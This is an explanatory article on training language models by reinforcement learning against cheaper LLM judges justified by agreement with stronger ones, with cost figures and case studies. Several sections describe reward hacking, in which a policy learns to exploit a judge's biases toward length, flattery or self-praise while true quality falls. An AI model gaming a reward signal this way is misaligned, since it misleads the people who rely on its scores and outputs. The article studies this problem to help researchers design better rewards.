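# Training a model against a cheaper, weaker judge because it agrees with a stronger one

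## How a judge becomes a reward, and the argument from agreement

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it answer prompts, scoring the answers, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by comparing a final number with the known solution or running the policy's code against tests. Such programs can't score essays, medical advice or written proofs, so developers often use a second language model, called the judge, to score them.

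A training run calls its judge very often, and the most capable models are expensive or rate-limited at that volume. Teams therefore use a smaller judge, commonly an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware). They defend the choice by showing that the small judge's verdicts match those of a stronger one on a sample of answers. This argument is often reasonable, but it depends on four premises, and the agreement figure is direct evidence about only one of them.

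### From an answer to a reward

Training one model on another's verdicts goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful outputs. They showed a model a written principle and two answers to the same prompt, and asked which answer was better. They used many such comparisons to train a preference model, a network that assigns a score to any answer. Then they trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, with that score as the reward. They called the method "RL from AI Feedback" to distinguish it from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people make the comparisons. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

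Some later pipelines drop the preference model and put the judge directly in the training loop. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge*, a tutorial for the company's NeMo Gym toolkit, gives a small example of training a model not to refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a Linux process. After the policy answers, the environment's code inserts the prompt and answer into a template and sends them to the judge, which writes an analysis and ends with one of two labels. The code then assigns a reward of 1 if the policy complied, 0 if it refused, or 0.5 if it finds no label. The training update uses only this number, and the judge's analysis stays in the logs.

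On richer tasks, the judge works through a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats as the common setup one in which the judge receives one criterion at a time and returns true or false. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights, so an answer that earns 8 points out of 10 receives 0.8. Because each criterion needs a separate call, judging eight answers to a single prompt on ten criteria takes eighty calls.

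### What the policy learns from a group of scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a widely used way of turning rewards into updates. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the method rewards each answer relative to the others. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the quantity that does this, the advantage of answer *i* in a group of *G* answers:

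A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of answer *i*, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a group of eight answers, of which six receive a reward of 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is about 0.263, so each answer at 0.8 gets an advantage of +0.47, the answer at 0.6 gets −0.28, and the answer at 0 gets −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the answer at 0.6 because its reward is below the group's mean, even though 0.6 seems like a decent reward by itself.

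Adding 0.1 to every reward in the group also raises the mean by 0.1, so all eight advantages stay the same. Halving every reward halves both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages again don't change. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, whether the answers were all excellent or all terrible. Ties among only some of the answers have the same effect on a smaller scale. In this group, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and the rewards don't indicate which of the six answers at 0.8 is best.

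Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to groups in which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Suppose a judge can only accept (1) or reject (0), and all eight answers to a hard prompt are bad. If the judge rejects all eight, there is no update, but if it wrongly accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. This is the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, so one mistaken acceptance on a hard prompt pushes the policy toward a bad answer about as hard as the method allows. In a group with four acceptances, each accepted answer gets only +1.

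This suggests comparing two judges by the advantages they produce. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) did this to choose a grader in *QED-Nano*, where they trained a small model to write proofs for olympiad problems. They reasoned that a constant shift between two graders has no effect on training.

### How to measure agreement

The usual statistics take verdicts one at a time and ignore the groups. Suppose that two judges each accept or reject the same 100 answers, with this result:

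| | Stronger judge accepts | Stronger judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge accepts | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| Weaker judge rejects | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two judges give the same verdict, here (80 + 5) / 100 = 85%. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would agree with the stronger judge almost as often, on 83 of the 100 items.

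Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement p_o with p_e, the agreement to expect if each judge handed out its verdicts at random while keeping its own acceptance rate:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, p_e = 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 ≈ 0.777, so κ = (0.85 − 0.777) / (1 − 0.777) ≈ 0.33. The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0.

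The same raw agreement can come with a much higher kappa. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example of two obstetricians who sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal and agree on 17, which is also 85%. One finds 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so they would agree on only 52% by chance, and their kappa is 0.69. When one category is rare, raw agreement mostly reflects agreement on the common one. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on each category separately. For the two judges above, agreement is 2 × 80 / (92 + 83) = 91% on acceptances and 2 × 5 / (8 + 17) = 40% on rejections.

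Krippendorff's alpha is similar and also handles numerical scores and more than two judges. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is computed from the pooled verdicts of all judges. In the example, alpha is 0.32. For numerical scores, a common version measures each disagreement as the squared difference between the scores. Alpha therefore falls if one judge scores every answer one point higher than another, even though GRPO would compute identical advantages from the two sets of scores.

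Two further rates measure the two kinds of error separately. The false-accept rate is the share of bad answers that a judge accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of good answers that it rejects. Strictly, both require an answer key, a set of known correct answers. Where none exists, researchers instead use the verdicts of the stronger judge or a panel of stronger judges, as Zhang and colleagues do with a majority vote of three models. Measured against the stronger judge, the weaker judge in the example has a false-reject rate of 3 in 83, or about 4%, and a false-accept rate of 12 in 17, or about 71%.

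For training, that last number is the alarming one, because a false accept gives the policy a bad answer to repeat, while a false reject deprives it of a good answer that it might have learned from. The estimate is also imprecise. A team that reported 85% agreement on 100 answers would have measured the rate that matters most on only 17 of them, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 47% to 87%.

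None of these figures shows whether the judges agree within a group. The judges could agree often across the sample because both pass most answers to easy prompts and fail most answers to hard ones, yet still rank the eight answers to any one prompt differently. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) is named for this gap between overall scores and choices among answers.

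### Reward hacking and over-optimization

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning the usual name for the trouble is reward hacking: the judge's score rises for reasons other than better answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three terms:

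score = true reward + bias + noise

The bias term covers whatever the judge systematically favours other than quality, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Under their definition, hacking occurs when the average bias term grows during training while the average true reward stalls or falls.

The true reward is normally out of sight, which made the effect hard to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way round this. They replaced human labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and kept track of the gold score, which the policy never saw. The gold score first rose and then fell. They called this over-optimization, and found that under reinforcement learning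 the gold score follows a simple curve,

R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, a measure of how far training has moved the policy's answers from where they started. The coefficient α governs the early gains and β the losses that set in later. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and any training beyond that point makes the answers worse by the gold model's standard. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so held out longer.

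The experiment closely resembles using a weak judge in place of a strong one. Gao and colleagues had trained every proxy to agree with the gold model, yet their scores still diverged under optimization. But they also found some weak evidence for their suspicion that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. If that holds, agreement on a sample does predict how much optimization a judge can withstand, at least among proxies built in the same way, which favours choosing judges by agreement. The result may not extend to an off-the-shelf judge from a different family, which has different tendencies.

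Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later studied how far a model can usefully be optimized against a given proxy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they trained proxies on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence allowed in training. Once *K* passes about log M, more optimization brings no further gain and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

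Guo and colleagues used no neural reward model for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large runs. In the final stage of training, they used preference-based rewards from a model only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps with that signal may lead to hacking.

### Measuring a model and training one

A judge doesn't need to be as reliable to measure a finished model as it does to supply a reward. The model's answers are already written when the judge reads them, so the judge's weaknesses can't influence them. Random errors cancel when scores are averaged over many answers. If the judge is too lenient by the same amount for every model, the difference between two models' scores stays the same. In the example of the 100 answers, the weaker judge would give a pass rate of 92% and the stronger one 83%, and a team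 that knows about this nine-point gap can subtract it.

During training, the answers begin to depend on the judge. Each update makes accepted answers more common, including answers like the 12 that only the weaker judge accepts. If those 12 share a feature that the policy can produce at will, the nine-point gap widens as the policy moves toward that feature. In the extreme case, every answer resembles the 12, so the weaker judge passes all of them and the stronger judge passes none. The weaker judge has not changed, and it still agrees with the stronger one on 85% of the original sample.

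*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) states that, under enough optimization pressure, a policy tends to satisfy the reward signal instead of the true objective when the signal is learnable and easier to satisfy. Evaluating a fixed model applies no such pressure, although developers apply a mild form of it if they then pick models by their scores.

A judge that is uniformly too harsh gives misleading benchmark scores but may still train a policy well, because GRPO discards anything that all the answers in a group share. This is one reason to expect that the judges that look best as measures need not be the best trainers, and Zhang and colleagues found that the two qualities do not always go together.

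### The argument from agreement

Two published cases use this argument. Qu and colleagues needed a grader that was both fast and faithful. In preliminary tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, graded proofs nearly as well as the larger GPT-OSS-120B, even with a smaller reasoning budget, so they used the smaller model as the training judge. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, wanted a judge that could tell whether a set of how-to instructions contains a mistake serious enough to defeat its purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed well with human annotators but was costly to run at scale, so they trained an open model of 8 billion parameters on its verdicts. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of examples and with the majority of the annotators on 80.5%, and the team used it both to score a benchmark and as the reward in training. Both teams also tested the trained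 policies, so neither relied on agreement alone.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The stronger judge would itself be an acceptable reward.
2. The weaker judge agrees with the stronger judge on a sample of answers.
3. The sample resembles what the policy will produce throughout training.
4. The disagreements that remain are too few, or too unsystematic, to steer the policy.

If all four are true, training against the weaker judge should produce roughly the same model as training against the stronger one, and that model should be good. Any of the four can be false on its own.

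Premise 1 is false if the stronger judge has faults that a policy can learn to exploit. A more capable judge is a better measure, but using it as a reward would put it under the same optimization pressure as any other judge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the over-optimization that occurs when the gold standard itself misses what people want. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Language models used as the standard also disagree with people quite often. When Chang and colleagues tried five frontier models as judges on 200 examples, the models agreed with the annotators' majority 76.5% to 83% of the time. A weaker judge that agrees perfectly with the stronger one makes the same errors.

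The agreement on the sample (premise 2) can fail even though the team has measured it, because the team may have measured the wrong thing. If most answers in the sample are good, a judge can reach 85% raw agreement while accepting most of the bad ones. A judge can also have high agreement over many prompts but poor agreement about which of eight answers to one prompt is best, which is the only comparison GRPO learns from.

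Premise 3 is in tension with the purpose of training, which is to change what the policy writes. A team usually has to choose its judge before the run, when the policy's final answers don't exist yet. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy built from answers in which longer ones are always better. The proxy then favours length in general, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. The proxy looked fine on the original answers because length and quality went together there. Gao and colleagues think the eventual fall in their gold scores comes mainly from this kind of failure, in which optimization moves the answers outside the range where the proxy is reliable. Premise 3 would also be false from the start if the sample came from other models, or from easier prompts than those in the run.

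Premise 4 can fail simply because the sample is too small to reveal a rare flaw. Suppose a flaw in the weaker judge shows up on one answer in a thousand. A sample of 200 answers will miss it about 82% of the time. Qu and colleagues trained on batches of 1,024 answers, so at that rate the flaw would show up about once per batch, and each time the reward would make similar answers a little more likely.

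The kind of disagreement matters more than the count. If the weaker judge's score is the stronger judge's score plus independent noise, training on it still tends to raise the stronger judge's score. Gao and colleagues show that when both parts are normally distributed, the expected gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, at a rate of Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), where *X* is the gold score and *Z* the noise. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, each one-point rise in the proxy score brings an expected rise of 0.8 points in the gold score. Such noise wastes some of the training and misleads anyone reading the reward curve, but it never makes further optimization harmful. A bias is different because the policy can learn to exploit it and gain extra reward in group after group. Agreement statistics do not distinguish noise from bias. If the judges disagree on fifteen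 of 100 answers, raw agreement is 85% whether those disagreements are random or all come from one habit of the weaker judge, such as passing any answer that praises itself.

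## An API judge and two self-hosted replacements for it

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, describe in detail what a strong judge costs in training and what happened when they replaced it. Their system, WebCatalyst, trains a model to write small browser games. For their main run, they used GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge, an OpenAI model they called through an API, a paid service that runs the model on the vendor's machines. They also trained against two open-weight judges that they could run on their own hardware.

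### A judge that plays the games

The policy was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It received a request for a game and had to return one complete HTML file. Reading the code was a poor way to judge the games. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them from their source code, its scores correlated at only 0.07 with people's ratings, and adding screenshots and a rubric raised this to 0.31. WebCatalyst's judge therefore plays each game before scoring it.

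GPT-5.6 Terra plays the game for up to eight turns. On each turn, it looks at a screenshot and chooses an action, such as a click or a held key. A separate call then compares the screenshots before and after the action and scores how the game responded. A final call reads the record of the whole session and scores the game from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions, and the code takes a weighted average of those scores. Severe faults cap the result. For example, a page where no meaningful interaction works gets at most 20.

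One rollout needs up to 17 calls, not counting retries. Each training step used 16 requests with five games each, so it had 80 rollouts and needed up to 1,360 calls. The team's access allowed 50 calls a minute, so 1,360 calls would take at least 27 minutes. In practice, judging one step took about 40 minutes.

The average rollout used about 121,560 tokens, the word fragments by which vendors bill. At $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, the cost works out as follows:

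- input: 112,270 tokens × $2 per million = $0.225
- output: 9,280 tokens × $12 per million = $0.111
- one rollout: $0.336
- one step of 80 rollouts: $26.88
- a run of 40 steps: $1,075

The total leaves out discounts for cached tokens and any retries the team did not log. About 43% of it went to playing the games, and the rest went to scoring them.

### The two replacements

The two open-weight judges, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, are successive models of the same size. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared all three judges with human ratings, rather than checking the Qwen models against GPT-5.6 Terra. For each of ten prompts, they collected games from seven or eight models of varying ability, just over 70 games in all. They played and rated the games without knowing which model had written each one, then computed the correlation between their ratings and each judge's scores.

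They also trained a policy against each judge and tested it on two benchmarks. WebGen-Bench measures whether ordinary web pages work as requested, and the Mini Games part of Cookie-Bench scores games on how they look and work.

| Training judge | Correlation with people | WebGen-Bench accuracy | Games: aesthetics | Games: functionality | Games: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 48.8 | 81.5 | 56.1 | 68.8 |
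| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.61 | 49.2 | 75.4 | 62.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.84 | 59.0 | 83.8 | 61.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 56.9 | 87.5 | 63.2 | 75.3 |

Training against Qwen3.6-27B, the judge that agreed least with people, also produced the worst policy. The policy learned to write games that worked better but looked worse. Its functionality score rose by 6.3 points and its aesthetics score fell by 6.1, so its total on the games hardly changed.

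Agreement does not predict which of the other two judges trains the better policy. Qwen3.8-27B had the slightly higher correlation, and its policy did better on web pages but worse on games. The sample is also too small to rank these two judges by correlation. If the games are independent, 70-odd ratings give a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.90 for the higher correlation and 0.71 to 0.88 for the lower. Only one run per judge is reported, so differences of two or three points between the trained policies may also be partly luck. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that training becomes relatively stable once a judge's correlation exceeds 0.8, but with only three judges, any threshold could lie anywhere between 0.61 and 0.81.

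Checking against people has a clear advantage over checking against the API judge, because it does not treat that judge's mistakes as correct. However, it does not show how similar the two judges are. Two sets of scores that correlate at 0.84 and 0.81 with the same human ratings could correlate with each other at anything from 0.36 to nearly 1. The result therefore supports Qwen3.8-27B as a judge of games, but does not show that it would reward the same games as GPT-5.6 Terra.

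The sample also made judging easier than it is in training. Games by a frontier model and by a small one tend to differ visibly, so a judge can get a high correlation by telling strong models from weak ones. In training, the judge has to rank five games that one policy wrote for the same request.

WebCatalyst also provides evidence on whether the stronger judge is an acceptable reward. In an earlier variant, the team trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's scores alone. Functionality rose from 56.1 to 60.5, but aesthetics dropped from 81.5 to 71.3, and the total fell to 65.9, below the untrained model's. The team then calibrated the scores against screenshots of reference games written by GPT-5.5, which brought the total to 70.3. Directing the reward to the code that ran during successful actions raised it further, to 75.3. All three runs used the same judge, whose correlation with people was 0.81, so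 whether training on it helped or did harm depended on the rest of the reward.

### What self-hosting saved

The run with Qwen3.8-27B used eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs for about 24 hours, or 192 GPU-hours. Four GPUs served the judge and four ran and trained the policy, so this figure covers the whole run. The $1,075 for GPT-5.6 Terra covers only the judge. The team estimates that the API run also used about 26.7 GPU-hours for its policy.

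A fair comparison has to include both parts. If a GPU-hour costs *p* dollars, the two runs cost the same when

192p = 1,075 + 26.7p,

which gives p ≈ $6.50. Below that price self-hosting is cheaper, and above it the API is. Dividing $1,075 by 192 would give $5.60, but this charges the self-hosted run for its policy's GPUs while the API run gets its own for nothing.

This calculation assumes that a team pays for GPUs only while they are working. A team that reserves eight GPUs for the duration also pays for them while they wait for the API. Forty steps with 40 minutes of judging each come to 26.7 hours of waiting, during which eight GPUs accumulate 213 GPU-hours. That is more than the entire self-hosted run, so self-hosting would be cheaper at any GPU price. (The waiting time in hours happens to equal the reported GPU-hours for the policy. If the team's 26.7 really refers to elapsed time,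 the reserved-GPU calculation is the right one.)

Self-hosting saved less time than one might expect, since the API run took at least 26.7 hours and the self-hosted run about 24. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that judging one step's games while the policy writes the next step's would make better use of the hardware, but the policy would then train on slightly outdated rollouts. They left this to future work. A higher API rate limit would also shorten the wait without changing the judge.

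### How many calls a run makes

For a run that judges its answers with rubrics, the number of calls is

calls = steps × prompts per step × rollouts per prompt × criteria per answer,

divided by the number of criteria that the judge handles in one call. The cost is the number of calls times the price of the tokens in each.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a typical configuration of 120 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. With ten criteria per answer, judged one at a time, a step needs 9,600 judge calls, and 100 steps need 960,000. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) measured similar loads, with 7,716 judge requests per step on medical prompts and 6,908 on science prompts. Requests averaged about 1,440 input tokens for the medical prompts and about 2,360 for the science prompts.

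The table below shows the cost of the 960,000 calls at 1,440 input tokens and an assumed 100 output tokens per call. The GPT-5.6 Terra price is the one WebCatalyst used in November 2026. The other prices come from *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026).

| Judge | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 / $15.00 | $5,590 |
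| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15.00 | $4,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 / $12.00 | $3,920 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 / $5.00 | $1,860 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 / $4.50 | $1,470 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 / $1.25 | $400 |

The cost depends heavily on output length and the size of the run. If GPT-5.6 Terra wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, its total would rise from $3,920 to about $14,300. The training run in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made three passes over 12,519 medical prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 601,000 answers. Judging those answers with GPT-5.6 Terra would cost about $24,500, at ten criteria per answer and the token counts behind the $3,920 figure.

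*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that using GPT-4o as the only judge in a training run cost $18.42, while a pair of cheaper judges cost $4.46. Saving about $14 is a weak reason to settle for a worse judge in a run that small.

Rate limits can be a bigger obstacle than price. At WebCatalyst's 50 requests a minute, the 9,600 calls in a single step would take 192 minutes, and the whole run would take more than 13 days. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1 with a limit of 200 requests a minute. At that rate, the judging for this run would still take over three days.

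Putting all ten criteria into one call cuts the number of requests tenfold, which shortens the wait to about 19 minutes per step at 50 requests a minute. It saves much less money, because the judge writes output for every criterion either way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judging criteria separately cost only 1.6 to 2.4 times as much as judging the whole rubric at once, mostly for this reason. A team whose only problem is the rate limit can therefore try batching before changing its judge.

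The table also shows that a cheap judge doesn't have to be open-weight, since the vendors' own small models cost a fraction of their large ones. Another advantage of open weights is that nobody can withdraw them. Chang and colleagues gave reproducibility as a reason for training their own judge instead of relying on an API. *QUBRIC* (2026) had to switch its evaluation judge from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the last experiments because Sonnet 4 had been retired.

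### Small trained judges in place of a large one

A self-hosted judge can still take a lot of compute. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to check a claim against a document by splitting the claim into questions, answering them from the document and deciding whether the document supports or refutes the claim. Seven rewards score each attempt. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, judged three of them and accounted for most of the GPU use.

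The team replaced Qwen3-32B with eight small classifiers, one for each kind of verdict the rewards required. The classifiers share a text encoder of about 400 million parameters and were trained on verdicts from Qwen3-32B in earlier runs, with between about 1,200 and 250,000 examples per task. Training against Qwen3-32B had taken 240 GPU-hours (120 hours on two H100s), while training against the classifiers took 48 (48 hours on one H100). Building the classifiers took another 24 GPU-hours but only has to be done once, so *K* runs take 24 + 48*K* GPU-hours instead of 240*K*.

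When the two small judges replaced the large one, average accuracy on nine benchmarks related to the training data fell from 86.3% to 85.8%. The untrained policy already scored 83.7% with a simple prompt, so reinforcement learning added 2.6 points with the large judge and 2.1 with the small ones. The replacement therefore lost about a fifth of the gain, though Roy Dipta and colleagues describe it as keeping about 99% of the accuracy. On two benchmarks unrelated to the training data, the average fell from 69.8% to 68.7%. The best prompt for the untrained policy gave 68.5% there, so the gain from training shrank from 1.3 points to 0.2. Some of these differences may be noise.

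The nine related benchmarks are also a weak test of a judge, because accuracy on them depends little on any one judged reward. When the team removed one of these rewards and kept the rest, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points, and by only 0.1 in two of three cases. On the unrelated benchmarks, the same removals lowered scores by 2.0 to 4.8 points, whereas switching to the small judges lowered them by 1.1. This is better evidence that the classifiers preserved much of the useful signal.

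The small judges get some help on this task because the training claims, unlike essays or medical advice, have known labels. One of the rewards checks the policy's verdict directly against the label. For two of the judged rewards, the code also compares the judge's conclusion with the label.

Much of the saving comes from not generating text. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge that writes out its verdicts took 492 seconds to score 50 answers on 385 criteria, while a trained probe took 31 seconds.

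### How other teams justify a cheaper judge

The practice of justifying a judge by its agreement with a stronger one dates to at least March 2025, when *Crossing the Reward Bridge* used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between its judge, the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and GPT-4o.

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) makes the argument most explicitly, though for a cheap closed model. The policy searches for the answer to a question, and the judge decides whether the policy's answer matches the known one. Gemini Flash Lite, the training judge, agreed with the more expensive Gemini Flash on 1,148 of 1,176 answers, or 97.6%. The team checked the 28 disagreements by hand and found Flash Lite wrong in 15 and Flash in 13, which suggests that the cheaper model is about as good at this task. Only four of Flash Lite's 15 errors were false accepts.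 This check misses any answers that both models misjudged, and two models from one vendor may well share mistakes. Still, the task is easy, because the judge is given the correct answer.

Ryu and colleagues had a harder task, scoring open-ended answers in medicine and science. They compared five candidate judges with three frontier models on 40 responses and chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the highest correlation, 0.71. Choosing the best of five on so small a sample tends to overstate its correlation. The comparison also showed that the candidates followed the frontier models fairly well on whether a statement was factually correct, but only moderately on whether it was necessary. The team therefore had the judge match statements to rubric criteria and derived necessity from the matches.

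Their results, like WebCatalyst's, show that the rest of the reward matters as well as the judge. With the usual rubric reward, which gives credit for covering the listed criteria, the trained policy wrote long answers with more errors and padding. GPT-5.4 preferred them to the untrained policy's answers only 10.6% of the time on medical prompts. With a reward that also penalized wrong or unnecessary statements, the figure was 68.0%. Both runs used the same judge, and its agreement with frontier models could not have predicted the difference, because the first reward did not have it check for padding.

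*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) comes closer than these to measuring what GRPO uses. The training judge was the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and the stronger judge was Claude Opus 4.8. Both scored 800 rollouts, four for each of 200 writing prompts, and the paper reports that their rankings within each prompt were largely consistent. However, the pairwise agreement figure excludes every pair that either judge scored as a tie. If the weaker judge misses a difference that the stronger one sees, the policy can't learn from that difference, but the agreement figure doesn't change. The rollouts also came from an off-the-shelf Qwen3-8B, so the comparison doesn't test how the judges would rank answers produced later in training.

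Like WebCatalyst's team, other teams compare their judges with people. *Writing-RL* (2025) chose Alibaba's qwen-plus for its low price and latency after finding that its agreement with human judges was 0.75, on par with DeepSeek-R1's and higher than GPT-4o's. The team also avoided GPT models because many writing benchmarks use them as judges, and training against the same judge would have biased the evaluation. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) had a doctor label 200 verdicts on answers from its own training method, which makes the sample more relevant than one drawn from other models. Its 8-billion-parameter training judge reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) of 0.81, against 0.85 for GPT-4.1. The team kept GPT-4.1 for the final evaluation.

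*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) says that dependence on GPT-4.1, the official grader of the medical benchmark HealthBench, makes training harder. On the benchmark's own test of graders, two open-weight models scored 0.693 and 0.681, close to GPT-4.1's 0.709. But when three graders of different strength scored the same model's answers, the weaker graders gave higher scores. The close agreement figures give little indication of this systematic leniency. Under GRPO, the leniency would do harm only if it favoured some answers to a prompt over others.

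*QUBRIC* compared judges by training a policy with each one, keeping the data, starting policy and settings fixed. According to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 32-billion-parameter judge gave results competitive with those of a 235-billion-parameter judge and a proprietary frontier model. The team's explanation is that applying a given rubric reliably matters more than general capability. This fits WebCatalyst's results, in which two Qwen judges with the same number of parameters produced very different policies.

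## Judges compared on fixed samples: citations, computer use and choosing the best answer

The most direct way to compare judges is to train a separate policy against each one, as *QUBRIC* did, but this is also the most expensive. A cheaper way is to collect answers once, have people label them, and run every judge on the same set. This can show how often each judge is wrong, in which direction, and whether more expensive judges make fewer errors, but not how accurate a judge remains once a policy starts adapting to it, because no policy is trained.

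### Citations: similar scores, different errors

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, compared eight judges on checking the citations in a long research report. The judge receives a claim and the text of the cited web page, and decides, yes or no, whether the page is about the claim's subject (source relevance) and whether it backs up the claim (factual support). One claim in the test calls the Taylor series a finite sum of terms and cites an online calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines the series as an infinite sum, so the citation passes on relevance and fails on factual support.

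The test used one report covering 25 topics. The team edited about 60% of its claims to introduce errors such as wrong dates, reversed causes and links to unrelated pages. The edited report had 624 pairs of claim and source, each judged on relevance and on factual support, for a total of 1,248 decisions. Six models labelled every decision. A person then reviewed all the labels and settled the 378 cases where the models disagreed. In the final labels, 79.3% of the citations pass on relevance but only 18.4% pass on factual support.

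The table gives each judge's price as a multiple of the cheapest judge's, with its F1 score and kappa against the labels. F1 is 2*a* / (2*a* + false accepts + false rejects), where *a* is the number of good citations that the judge accepts.

| Judge | Relative price | Relevance: F1 | Relevance: kappa | Support: F1 | Support: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
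| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |

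Price is a poor guide to quality in this comparison. GPT-5-mini did best on relevance and cost about twice as much as the cheapest judge. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest scores on factual support, but the 95% intervals of all eight F1 scores overlap.

The F1 scores on relevance overstate how good the judges are, because most of the citations are relevant. A judge that accepted every citation would score 0.885, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini beat that.

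Judges with similar scores can also make very different errors. On factual support, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same F1 and kappa. Leung and colleagues also report both judges' false-reject rates, and the other figures below follow from those rates and the F1 scores.

| Factual support | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| False-reject rate | 18% | 47% |
| Good citations rejected, of 115 | 21 | 54 |
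| False-accept rate | 14% | 2% |
| Bad citations accepted, of 509 | 71 | 12 |

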